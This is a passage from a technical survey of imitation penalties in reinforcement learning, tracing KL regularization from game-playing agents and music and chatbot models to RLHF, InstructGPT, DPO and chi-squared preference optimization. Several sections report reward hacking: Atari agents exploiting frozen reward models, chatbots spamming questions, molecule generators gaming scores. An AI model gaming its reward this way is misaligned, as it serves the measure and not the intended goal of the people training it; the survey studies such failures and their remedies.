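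*Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob and colleagues, 2022) applies a penalty of this kind during search, when a program works out its next move. Imitation predicts human moves well but also copies human blunders, while search and self-play produce strong moves that can look quite unlike human ones. In chess and Go, search with a penalty for leaving an imitation policy played better than imitation alone and predicted strong players' moves more accurately. A strong player's move seems to lie between the typical human move and the one that pure calculation would choose, so combining the two can improve prediction.

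Diplomacy players move at the same time, so the search methods used in chess don't work. Programs for such games often use *regret minimization*. The program simulates the turn many times, and after each simulation it shifts every player's probabilities toward the orders that would have done better against the other players' orders so far. Ordinary versions of this method predict the moves of expert Diplomacy players poorly. The piKL algorithm adds a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the imitation policy. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played substantially better.

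Because piKL applies the same penalty to the simulated opponents, it also predicts that they will act roughly as people do. This matters for cooperation, since a plan that relies on a neighbor's support fails if no human would think of giving it. But the same coefficient also controls the agent's own play, so a penalty strong enough to make the predictions realistic limits the agent's search for better moves.

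*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin et al., 2022) replaced the single coefficient in the search with a distribution of coefficients. The program can then model opponents who range from very human-like to more calculating, and choose its own moves with a weaker penalty. The agent also used this search during self-play training, so it learned to estimate who was winning from games among players with human habits.

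Two versions of the resulting agent, Diplodocus, played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on an Elo scale. Since the field included beginners, the average scores partly reflect how well the agents took advantage of weak players. Doing so is part of the skill in a seven-player game, and it also depends on predicting what people will do.

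## How did imitation terms reach language model training?

The KL penalty in RLHF closely resembles AlphaStar's, but the papers that brought the penalty to language models credit a program that composed melodies and a study of chatbots, both of which drew on control theory. A separate project trained DQfD on human preferences instead of game scores. Language model researchers cite it for its use of preferences but did not adopt its imitation loss.

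### Melodies and chatbots

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a recurrent network, an older type of neural network that generates a sequence one item at a time. The network had learned to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs, but the melodies it generated wandered, and 63 percent of their notes belonged to passages that repeated a note excessively. The researchers wrote rewards for following rules of music theory, such as staying in key and repeating short motifs. They considered these rules an incomplete measure of a good melody, so they did not want reinforcement learning to erase what the network had learned from real songs.

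Earlier researchers had used a cloned network only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning then overwrote it. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the network, p, and trained a second one to

maximize  E[reward]/c − KL(π, p)

Multiplying by c gives the general objective from the first section, where c is the imitation coefficient and the frozen copy is the reference policy. The divergence is the reverse KL that RLHF later used.

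In the best versions of the method, excessive repetition almost disappeared, and the share of notes in motifs rose from 6 percent to about 75 percent. Listeners significantly preferred the new melodies. When a network was trained on the rules alone, without the penalty, the average log-probability of its notes under the frozen copy fell to −3.65, or a probability of about 1 in 38. The network had 38 possible actions, so by that measure its choices resembled real songs no more than random ones would.

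The same method worked less well for designing drug-like molecules. The model could exploit the reward by writing a single nitrogen atom or a long chain of carbon, so the researchers had to add penalties against both. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30 to 36 percent, but a standard score for drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model favored simple, carbon-rich molecules. Jaques and colleagues note that the frozen copy also gave carbon a high probability. A KL penalty gives little protection against a flaw that the reference policy shares.

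Offline reinforcement learning entered this line of work through chatbots. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots. They computed rewards from signs of enjoyment, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer conversations, and added a reward for asking questions. The new chatbots learned from this fixed dataset, choosing each word from a vocabulary of 20,000. Most possible sentences were absent from the data, so a Q-function had to estimate their value by extrapolation.

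The study cites Fujimoto, Meger and Precup's work on this problem and adapts their method, BCQ, to sample words from a pretrained language model and choose the one with the highest Q-value. The researchers compared this version with Q-learning under a KL penalty toward the same model. People who chatted with the bots rated them on five seven-point scales. The totals averaged 10.6 for the BCQ version, 11.9 for Q-learning without a constraint, and between 14.0 and 14.7 for the versions with the KL penalty. The comparison may be unfair to BCQ because the adaptation leaves out the network that adjusts each sampled action.

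The unconstrained chatbot asked a question on every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote more plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful. They also drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality higher. Jaques and colleagues believe their rewards covered only part of what makes a good conversation. The penalty prevented reinforcement learning from damaging the chatbots' language, but it could not make the rewards a better measure of quality.

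In this study, the penalty guarded against both misjudged sentences and a flawed reward, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. An unconstrained chatbot that asks endless questions is exploiting a flawed reward that it has estimated correctly, but its garbled phrases could come from either problem.

### Atari agents that learned from preferences

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined DQfD with a learned reward. The agents played nine Atari games without access to the score, which the researchers also blanked out on the screen. The researchers used the same demonstrations as Hester and colleagues.

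The agent first trained on the demonstrations with DQfD's margin loss. It then played, and an annotator compared pairs of clips from its games. Each clip lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The reward model learned to predict the annotator's choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each clip by the sum of its predicted rewards. After a second pre-training phase, now with meaningful rewards for the TD losses, the agent played 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. After each round, the annotator compared new clips and the reward model was updated. The replay buffer stored no rewards. The reward model recalculated them whenever training sampled a transition, so each update also changed the rewards for old experience and for the demonstrations.

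The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons, which let the researchers run many experiments. They also tested human annotators.

Demonstrations helped greatly in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q-Bert, and agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. An agent that never reaches anything valuable gives the annotator little to compare, so the demonstrations helped the reward model as well as the policy. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single recorded game, improved performance significantly. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Agents trained on both preferences and demonstrations outscored agents trained by imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games.

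The table compares these agents, trained with the full number of comparisons, with DQfD agents trained on the true score.

| Game | Average human demonstration | DQfD with the true score | DQfD with a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 106,000 | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 4,640 | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 42,500 | 52,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 12,400 | 500 |
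| Enduro | 641 | 1,930 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 11 | 19 |

The learned reward did better in Private Eye and Pong and worse in the other seven games. The comparisons covered less than 1 percent of the steps the agents played, so the two kinds of agent had very different amounts of information. Some of the gap comes from other changes to the games. In Seaquest, for example, the agents no longer received a signal when a game ended, and they never learned to bring their submarine up for air.

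### Where imitation hurt, and where the reward failed

In Enduro, a racing game, the human demonstrator played poorly. Agents trained on preferences alone scored about 1,600, while those that also had demonstrations scored about 1,200. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the margin loss during training. This raised the score in Enduro but lowered it in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so they listed the idea among their failures. In ForgER's Lunar Lander experiments, gradual removal worked well with good demonstrations. Neither result supports using one schedule for every task, and the two methods also removed different things. ForgER removed the demonstrations from the batches altogether, while Ibarz and colleagues removed only the loss that trained the agent to copy them.

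Imitation could also do harm through the reward model. In some runs, the program paired clips of the agent's early play with clips from the demonstrations and automatically labeled the demonstration as better. These automatic labels helped in the three games where rewards are hardest to find, but lowered the score in Breakout. A good Breakout player knocks a tunnel through the wall of bricks and sends the ball behind it. The demonstrator never did this, so the labels rewarded a weaker style of play.

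DQfD could also fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the demonstrations. The researchers once blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own games, and this mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that relied on demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models from successful runs by freezing them and training new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit errors in the frozen models, and their predicted reward rose dramatically while their true score collapsed. When the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, this exploitation did not last, because the annotator could mark the new behavior as bad once it appeared in the clips.

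DQfD's margin loss applies only to recorded states, so it doesn't directly penalize the agent for exploiting a loophole anywhere else. A KL penalty applies in every state the agent visits, which makes it the more natural defense against a faulty reward model, although Ibarz and colleagues did not test a KL penalty.

Human annotators introduced a different kind of error. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalize death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The reward model had learned the annotators' preferences, but the experiment measured the game score.

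### From a pretrained reference to a supervised one

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They cite the Atari research, including the paper by Ibarz and colleagues, as earlier work on learning rewards from people. They write that they follow *Sequence Tutor* and the chatbot study in using a penalty to keep the model from drifting.

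Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the Atari paper, also worked on this project, so the team knew of DQfD's imitation loss. One likely reason they chose the KL penalty instead is that it needs no demonstrations of the task. Ziegler and colleagues were interested in tasks without good supervised data, and they could use a pretrained language model as the reference.

The language model was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers chose the best of four responses, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained the language model on the reward model's score minus the KL penalty.

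Ziegler and colleagues write that the penalty encourages variety, as an entropy bonus does, and keeps the policy where the reward model's scores are valid. In two of the tasks, it also helped define the goal. Labelers judged only whether a continuation was positive in tone or vivid in description, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When training used 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for tone and 86 percent for description.

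In summarization, by contrast, the model trained on 60,000 comparisons mostly copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant openings. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones, but not to those from a simple program that copied the first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. As in the Atari experiments, continuing to collect comparisons during training helped. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries 71 percent of the time to those of a model whose reward model was trained only on the original model's summaries.

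Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, changed the reference policy to a model trained on human summaries. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on Reddit posts and the summaries their writers had added. They then used a KL penalty, a technique they credit to the chatbot study, to keep the policy near this supervised model. From this point the reference policy imitated people doing the task itself, as AlphaStar's did.

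The trained policy did better than the people whose summaries the reference had learned from. Labelers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from the trained models writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, labelers still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter trained model about 65 percent of the time.

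Stiennon and colleagues also included the human-written summaries in their comparisons, but they asked people to judge them. Automatically labeling the human summary as better, as in the Atari runs, would have been wrong in 43 percent of the comparisons with that supervised model.

### The two anchors in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to general requests. Their models, called InstructGPT, started from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked the models' outputs. The supervised dataset had about 13,000 prompts, the reward model's dataset 33,000, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000 from customers. The full objective is to

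maximize  E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ · E[log π(z)]

In the first average, x is a customer's prompt, y is the current policy's response, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. In the second, z is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The coefficients β and γ set the strength of two separate anchors.

The first anchor is the KL penalty. If the policy gives a response eight times the probability that the SFT model gives it, the reward falls by β · log 8, or about 2.08β. If the policy makes a response less likely than the SFT model does, the reward gets a small bonus. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the net reduction is β times the reverse KL. Ouyang and colleagues say they follow Ziegler's and Stiennon's papers, and they include the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model.

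The second anchor rewards the model for predicting pretraining text. Like behavior cloning, it minimizes a forward KL on its data. InstructGPT thus combines this forward KL with a reverse KL on the model's own responses.

Suppose the model gives the correct next word in a French sentence a probability of 50 percent, and reinforcement learning lowers this to 5 percent. The loss on that word then rises from 0.69 to 3.00 whenever such a sentence appears in the pretraining sample. The KL penalty reflects the change only if a customer's prompt leads the model to write French, which would be rare because more than 96 percent of the dataset was English.

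The results fit this account. Models trained without the pretraining loss did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French, even though they had the KL penalty. Adding the pretraining loss greatly reduced these declines and hardly changed how much labelers liked the responses. Some of the lost skill may already have been missing from the SFT model, in which case the KL penalty would have made it harder to recover.

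In 85 percent of comparisons, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's. They even preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These results measure the whole procedure, including supervised training, so they don't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

The contractors' example responses affect the last stage of training only through the model's starting point and π_SFT. Neither anchor directly rewards the model for reproducing those responses.

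### What each older method corresponds to

Each of the four older methods has a close counterpart in language model training, though the counterpart is often similar in form without being derived from the older method.

| Older method | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| DQfD's margin loss | SFT, or a supervised loss mixed into reinforcement learning | DQfD also has to protect a Q-function from overrated actions |
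| AlphaStar's KL penalty | The KL penalty in RLHF | AlphaStar's reward was the true result of the match |
| AWAC | Fine-tuning on sampled responses, weighted or filtered by reward | AWAC learns a critic and keeps adding to its data |
| TD3+BC | A preference loss with an added SFT term | TD3+BC's critic learns from its own estimates |

InstructGPT's second anchor, the loss on pretraining text, looks most like DQfD, because each update combines reinforcement learning with a supervised loss on fixed human data. But DQfD's demonstrations show how to do the task, while the pretraining text preserves skills that training on the task might erase. Ouyang and colleagues present the loss as a remedy for the lower test scores and name no precedent for it. DQfD's protection against extrapolation also matters less for PPO, which learns from responses that the model has written and the reward model has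 scored. SFT before reinforcement learning corresponds to DQfD's pre-training, except that InstructGPT does not train on the demonstrations again during reinforcement learning.

DQfD's other benefit, helping the agent find reward in the first place, also matters when language models train on mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training samples 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 0.16 percent. A worked solution from a person or a stronger model gives the model a success to learn from, much as the recordings did in Montezuma's Revenge.

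How strongly the model learns from that solution depends on the loss. Suppose only one next token leads to the answer, and the model gives it a probability of 1 percent. The supervised loss raises that token's score (the number from which the network computes its probability) with a gradient of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The gradient of the expected reward is only 0.01 · 0.99, or about 0.01, because the model so rarely tries the token. The supervised gradient is therefore a hundred times as large, which helps if the solution is good and does harm if it is poor. A KL penalty toward the original model opposes this change, so a developer who uses both has to decide which takes priority.

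The stated purposes of AlphaStar's penalty and the one in RLHF only partly overlap. DeepMind wanted AlphaStar to keep practicing a variety of human strategies. Stiennon and colleagues similarly hoped their penalty would keep the policy from collapsing to a single kind of output, but they also wanted it to keep summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. AlphaStar didn't need the second function because the game's rules determined who won.

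In language model training, the counterpart of AWAC is to sample several responses, score them, and fine-tune the model on the good ones. If the samples come from the reference policy and are weighted by exp(r/β), the ideal result is π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, which is also the optimal policy for RLHF's KL-penalized objective. Filtering instead keeps the responses above a cutoff and weights them equally. Suppose four equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. With exponential weights at β = 1, the model should produce them 3, 9, 24 and 64 percent of the time. If the developer fine-tunes on only the better half, the model produces each of the last two 50 percent of the time.

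Repeating the procedure loosens the constraint. A second round that samples from the new model multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, which gives π_ref · exp(2r/β), so two ideal rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.5. AWAC's growing buffer loosens its constraint in a similar way, but more slowly because the buffer keeps the old data. AWAC's critic also rates each action, while the simplest language model versions give the whole response a single score.

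The relative of TD3+BC is a *preference loss*, which trains the language model directly on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses β · log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for adding an SFT loss to such a method. It looks for the policy that does best against a pessimistic choice of reward function:

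max over π, min over r:  η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π, π_ref)) + L(r)

Here L(r) measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons, E_base[r] is the average reward of a baseline policy's responses, and η sets how pessimistic the objective is. Several reward functions may fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well. Minimizing over r favors one that gives the new policy little advantage over the baseline, so a response cannot keep a high reward merely because no comparison has tested it.

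The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this becomes an SFT loss. Assume that the order of the maximum and the minimum can be reversed. For a given r, the best policy is π_opt, and it achieves β · log Z. Since r equals β · log(π_opt/π_ref) + β · log Z, subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels log Z:

β · log Z − E_base[r] = −β · E_base[log π_opt] + constant

The remaining objective to minimize is the loss on the comparisons plus ηβ times the average of −log π_opt over the baseline's responses. The first term is the DPO loss, because log Z also cancels when L(r) compares two responses to the same prompt. The second term is the SFT loss on the baseline's responses.

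TD3+BC adds its cloning term for a related reason, but in its case a feedback loop inflates the critic's overestimates. A reward fitted to comparisons can be wrong about an untested response, but it has no such loop. The cloning term is also the only part of TD3+BC's actor objective that ties the policy to the data, whereas DPO already contains a reference policy and the SFT loss adds a second anchor.

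## Should the policy match the data or only avoid what the data lack?

All the imitation terms described so far keep a policy close to data, but "close" can mean two things. A *density constraint* makes the policy take each action about as often as the data do. A *support constraint* forbids actions that the data never or almost never contain and lets the policy choose freely among the rest.

Suppose the data for some state contain a common action 98 percent of the time, a rare action 2 percent of the time, and a third action never. The critic correctly values the common action at 0.2 and the rare one at 1.0, but wrongly values the unseen one at 5.0. The table lists the best policy under different rules, with an imitation coefficient of 0.5 for each penalty.

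| Rule | Common action | Rare action | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Support constraint | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | 90.8% | 9.2% | 0% |
| Forward KL | 10.2% | 0.25% | 89.5% |
| Chi-squared | 96.4% | 3.6% | 0% |

Reverse KL rules out the unseen action, but it also keeps the policy from using the rare one. Always taking the rare action would gain 0.8 in value but add a penalty of 0.5 · log 50, or about 1.96. Lowering the coefficient to β = 0.13 raises the rare action's probability to about 90 percent. So when unseen actions have exactly zero probability in the data, a weak reverse-KL penalty behaves much like a support constraint.

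Forward KL penalizes the policy only for putting too little probability on what the data contain, so the policy puts most of its probability on the false 5.0. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that a developer may then be unable to identify the best policy from a fixed dataset, unless they restrict the policy to recorded actions or assume that some actions' rewards reveal the rewards of others.

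The chi-squared divergence is the sum of (π − π_ref)²/π_ref over the actions. Like reverse KL, it is infinite if the policy takes an action that the reference never takes, but it penalizes a large increase over a small reference probability far more heavily. The equal coefficients in the table don't make the penalties equally strong, so only the pattern in each row is meaningful.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) depends on how far apart the actions are:

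MMD²(π, π_b) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are actions from the policy, y and y′ are actions from the data, and the kernel k is a similarity score that falls as two actions move apart. If every action in the data is a torque of 0 and the policy always outputs 0.1, the reverse KL is infinite, but MMD² with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 is only about 0.01. MMD therefore gives only a small penalty to new actions that resemble recorded ones.

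### The case for support, and a failed replication

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) introduced BEAR, the offline method that improved slowly in the AWAC experiments, in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*. They argue that a density constraint is stricter than necessary. If the behavior policy acts almost at random, a policy that matches it will too, even when the data are sufficient to learn the task well.

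They define the allowed policies as those that never take an action whose probability under the behavior policy is below a threshold ε. For such a set, they bound the expected gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value by

γ/(1 − γ)² · [C · (average error) + (1 − γ)/γ · α]

C measures how far the allowed policies can take the agent from the data, and α measures the loss from excluding better policies. Raising ε lowers C and raises α. The error refers to a single update of the Q-function. The argument for considering only support is that a large network should fit every region with enough data about equally well, so its error should depend on whether an action appears in the data and much less on how often it appears.

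BEAR doesn't know the behavior policy, so it can't apply the threshold directly. Instead, it limits the MMD between a few actions sampled from the actor and a few from a model of the data. Minimizing the exact MMD would make the two distributions match completely, but an estimate from four or five samples captures little of their shape. In simulations by Kumar and colleagues, the MMD estimated from a few samples was slightly lower between a bell curve and a uniform distribution over its range than between the bell curve and itself. Minimizing this estimate should therefore push the actor toward the range of actions in the data without making it copy how often each one appears. *Uncertainty Weighted Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that this justification is largely empirical and reports unstable training with BEAR on some narrow datasets.

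On data from half-trained policies for simulated robots, BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ and unconstrained TD3. Replacing BEAR's MMD constraint with a KL constraint worked well on expert data but less well on data from half-trained policies. The KL version did well on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper and Walker2d its Q-values tended to diverge, and it still trailed the MMD version after extensive tuning.

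In the 2019 study cited above, Wu and colleagues found no such advantage. They compared four penalties within a common framework, BRAC (behavior regularized actor critic): MMD, ordinary KL, and versions of KL and of the Wasserstein distance that need no model of the behavior policy. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For each penalty and each of four robots, they tried six learning rates and five coefficients. All four penalties then performed about equally well. Two further divergences designed to match support brought no clear benefit.

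Wu and colleagues also found that testing a KL penalty with the settings that work best for MMD makes KL look worse than it is. This may explain part of the disagreement, although Kumar and colleagues did tune their KL constraint separately. When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR with its recommended limit, its automatically adjusted coefficient kept rising, which implies that the policy almost never satisfied the limit. BEAR was in effect using a strong MMD penalty, so its success is weak evidence for support constraints.

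These results agree with Fujimoto and Gu's remark that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one divergence over another. The remark would be too strong as a claim about every dataset, because the choice matters in the three-action example. The BRAC study suggests why it may not have mattered for the robots. Noise in the behavior policy leads a robot into many different states, but the data seldom contain many different actions from one state. Wu and colleagues expected the distinction to matter more in tasks with fewer states or in *contextual bandits*, where the agent makes a single decision in each situation. RLHF is a contextual bandit if the whole response to a prompt counts as one action.

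### Penalizing low density directly

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a different group from the one behind BRAC, constrain the policy through an explicit estimate of how likely each action is in the data. Their method, SPOT, trains a generative model of the recorded actions and then has the actor

maximize  E[Q(s, π(s)) + λ · log π_b(π(s)|s)]

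where π_b is the model's estimate. They compared SPOT with five other methods, including BEAR, BCQ and TD3+BC, at several levels of strictness. To measure strictness, they looked at the density of the actions each policy chose and took the value that only the lowest 5 percent fell below. SPOT had the highest scores at every level. BEAR performed poorly and satisfied only a loose constraint, which agrees with the BRAC result.

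SPOT scored a total of 773.0 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 698.5 for CQL and 677.4 for TD3+BC. On six AntMaze datasets it scored 359.6, below IQL's 392.4 but far above TD3+BC's 120.2. Some of the locomotion lead may come from tuning, since Wu and colleagues tried several values of λ in the simulator and took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper. When they replaced SPOT's density model with a single bell curve, scores fell, especially in the mazes and on data that mixed two policies.

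SPOT's penalty still depends on how common an action is within the support. In the three-action example, the policy always takes the rare action if λ is below about 0.21 and the common one if λ is higher. The formula is a reverse-KL penalty without the term that rewards randomness. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this dependence. Its penalty is zero inside the estimated support and λ outside it, so the policy can choose freely among recorded actions. But the fixed penalty must be large enough to keep the policy from choosing the unseen action, which in this example requires λ to exceed 4.

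### When one coefficient has to serve every state

Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, but they merge onto a highway in many ways, some of them bad. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that density constraints fail on such data because one coefficient has to suit both situations.

Suppose a maze has a wide room and a narrow hallway. In the room, the right move makes up 5 percent of the moves in the data, and its value is 0.8 higher than that of the others. In the hallway, the safe move makes up 99.9 percent of the moves in the data, but the critic wrongly values a move into the wall 1.0 higher than the safe move.

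| Reverse-KL coefficient | Right move in the room | Move into the wall in the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.156 | 90% | 38% |

A support constraint with a threshold of 1 percent solves both problems, since it allows the right move in the room and forbids the move into the wall.

In a simulated maze, Singh and colleagues found that CQL and advantage-weighted regression copied the aimless movements in the rooms and got stuck. With weaker constraints, the agents hit the walls in the hallways. Singh and colleagues also proved that when how far the policy must depart from the data varies greatly between states, even the best single coefficient may give little guaranteed improvement.

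ReDS changes which actions CQL penalizes. Ordinary CQL lowers the Q-values of the policy's actions and raises those of recorded actions, including common but poor ones. ReDS trains a second policy to find those poor actions by cloning the data with weights of exp(−A/τ), where A is the advantage and τ sets how sharply the weights vary. This is AWAC's weighting with the sign reversed. ReDS then lowers the Q-values of the poor actions too, so the policy can prefer a rare good action.

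The method was tested on new AntMaze datasets. In the "noisy" ones, the amount of random variation changes from place to place, and in the "biased" ones, the preferred direction changes from place to place.

| Dataset | CQL | IQL | ReDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, noisy | 55 | 44 | 73 |
| Medium maze, biased | 73 | 48 | 74 |
| Large maze, noisy | 42 | 39 | 53 |
| Large maze, biased | 50 | 41 | 45 |

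ReDS helped most on the noisy datasets, where the divergence between a CQL policy and the data varied most across states. Its standard deviation was 18 there, compared with 9 for the biased datasets and 2 for the original D4RL mazes. BEAR scored zero on all four datasets, so aiming to constrain only support is evidently not enough without a good way of doing it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, though, because each kept the settings chosen for D4RL.

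The low variation in D4RL may explain the conflicting results. If the data are about equally varied in every state, one well-tuned coefficient can suit every state, and density constraints do well. The BRAC datasets came from half-trained policies with the same kinds of noise added everywhere, so they probably had this property too, although none of these studies measured it.

### A reference that is too confident

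A penalty can also fail because of its reference policy. Rudner and colleagues examined the usual procedure in robotics, which fits a neural network to expert demonstrations and uses it as the reference in a reverse-KL penalty. For each state, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation σ₀ of a normal distribution over actions.

Training rewards the network for giving high probability to the demonstrated actions, but sets no target for states outside the demonstrations. Ideally, the network's action distribution would be wide in those states, since it has no evidence about what the expert would do there. But in the simulated door task, the variance was small along the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, and it kept falling during training.

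For bell curves, the reverse KL is

log(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − 1/2

where μ and σ belong to the trained policy and μ₀ is the reference's mean. Let the policy's mean be 0.5 away from the reference's and let σ be 0.1. The last column gives the size of the gradient of log π_ref at the policy's mean action, which sets how hard the penalty pulls on that action.

| σ₀ | Reverse KL | Pull toward the reference |
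|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 1,297 | 5,000 |

The pull is therefore strongest where the reference is extrapolating beyond its data. Rudner and colleagues found that this makes training slow and unstable and leads to worse policies. The direction of the divergence contributes to the problem, since forward KL would be only about 14 in the last row.

A lower limit on σ₀ stops the explosion, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward a mean that is often wrong. A distribution with heavier tails reduced the problem without removing it. The paper's solution was to use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as the reference. This relaxes the penalty in unfamiliar states, and the resulting agents clearly outperformed earlier methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

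### Changing the divergence in preference training

In language model training, the choice of divergence also determines the form of a preference loss. DPO's stand-in for the reward, β · log ρ with ρ = π/π_ref, comes from the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty. For forward KL, Zhao and colleagues give the best policy as

π_opt = β · π_ref/(λ − r)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = λ − β/ρ. Since λ cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, a forward-KL version of DPO would use −β/ρ. If the penalty is instead the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, the same calculation gives β · (ρ + log ρ).

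These expressions show how much reward a change in probability requires. The table gives this reward in units of β, relative to a response whose probability has not changed.

| Penalty | Extra reward to become 100 times as likely | Drop in reward to become 100 times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Forward KL | 1.0 | 99 |
| Reverse KL plus half chi-squared | 103.6 | 5.6 |

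Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for dropping a response that the reference produces. Chi-squared heavily penalizes it for promoting a response that the reference rarely produces, which is the mistake that overestimated rewards mainly cause.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to prevent overfitting when a model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO to add an implicit chi-squared penalty to the loss.

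The three-action example shows what "too weak" can mean. A language model never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so in this version the reference gives the unseen action a probability of one in a million.

| Penalty | β | Common action | Rare action | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.5 | 89.6% | 9.1% | 1.3% |
| Reverse KL | 0.2 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |
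| Chi-squared | 0.01 | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0.02% |
| Chi-squared | 0.001 | 0% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

With reverse KL, no coefficient gives the rare action a probability above about 11.5 percent. If the coefficient is small enough for the policy to prefer the rare action to the common one, the policy prefers the unseen action, with its false value of 5.0, even more. With chi-squared, the policy selects the rare action and almost excludes the unseen one over a wide range of coefficients.

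The reason is how fast each penalty grows as an action's reference probability p falls. A policy that always takes the action has a reverse KL of log(1/p), which is 3.9 for the rare action and 13.8 for the unseen one. Its chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1, or 49 and 999,999. In a dataset of n responses sampled from the reference, about np take this action, so the variance of their average reward is proportional to 1/(np). As p falls, chi-squared grows at the same rate as this variance, while KL grows far more slowly.

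Huang and colleagues prove that the amount of data χPO needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, a condition called single-policy concentrability. The data need not cover every policy the model might have learned. A simple measure of coverage is the largest ratio of an action's probability under the desired policy to its probability under the reference policy, which is 50 for a policy that always takes the rare action.

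Such ratios can become very large for long responses. If a policy makes each of 100 tokens only 5 percent more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely. If it makes each token twice as likely, the ratio is about 10³⁰, while the KL penalty is only 69β. A chi-squared penalty on whole responses could therefore block harmless improvements, and a guarantee that depends on the ratio would be very weak.

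### Forward KL and the loss of variety

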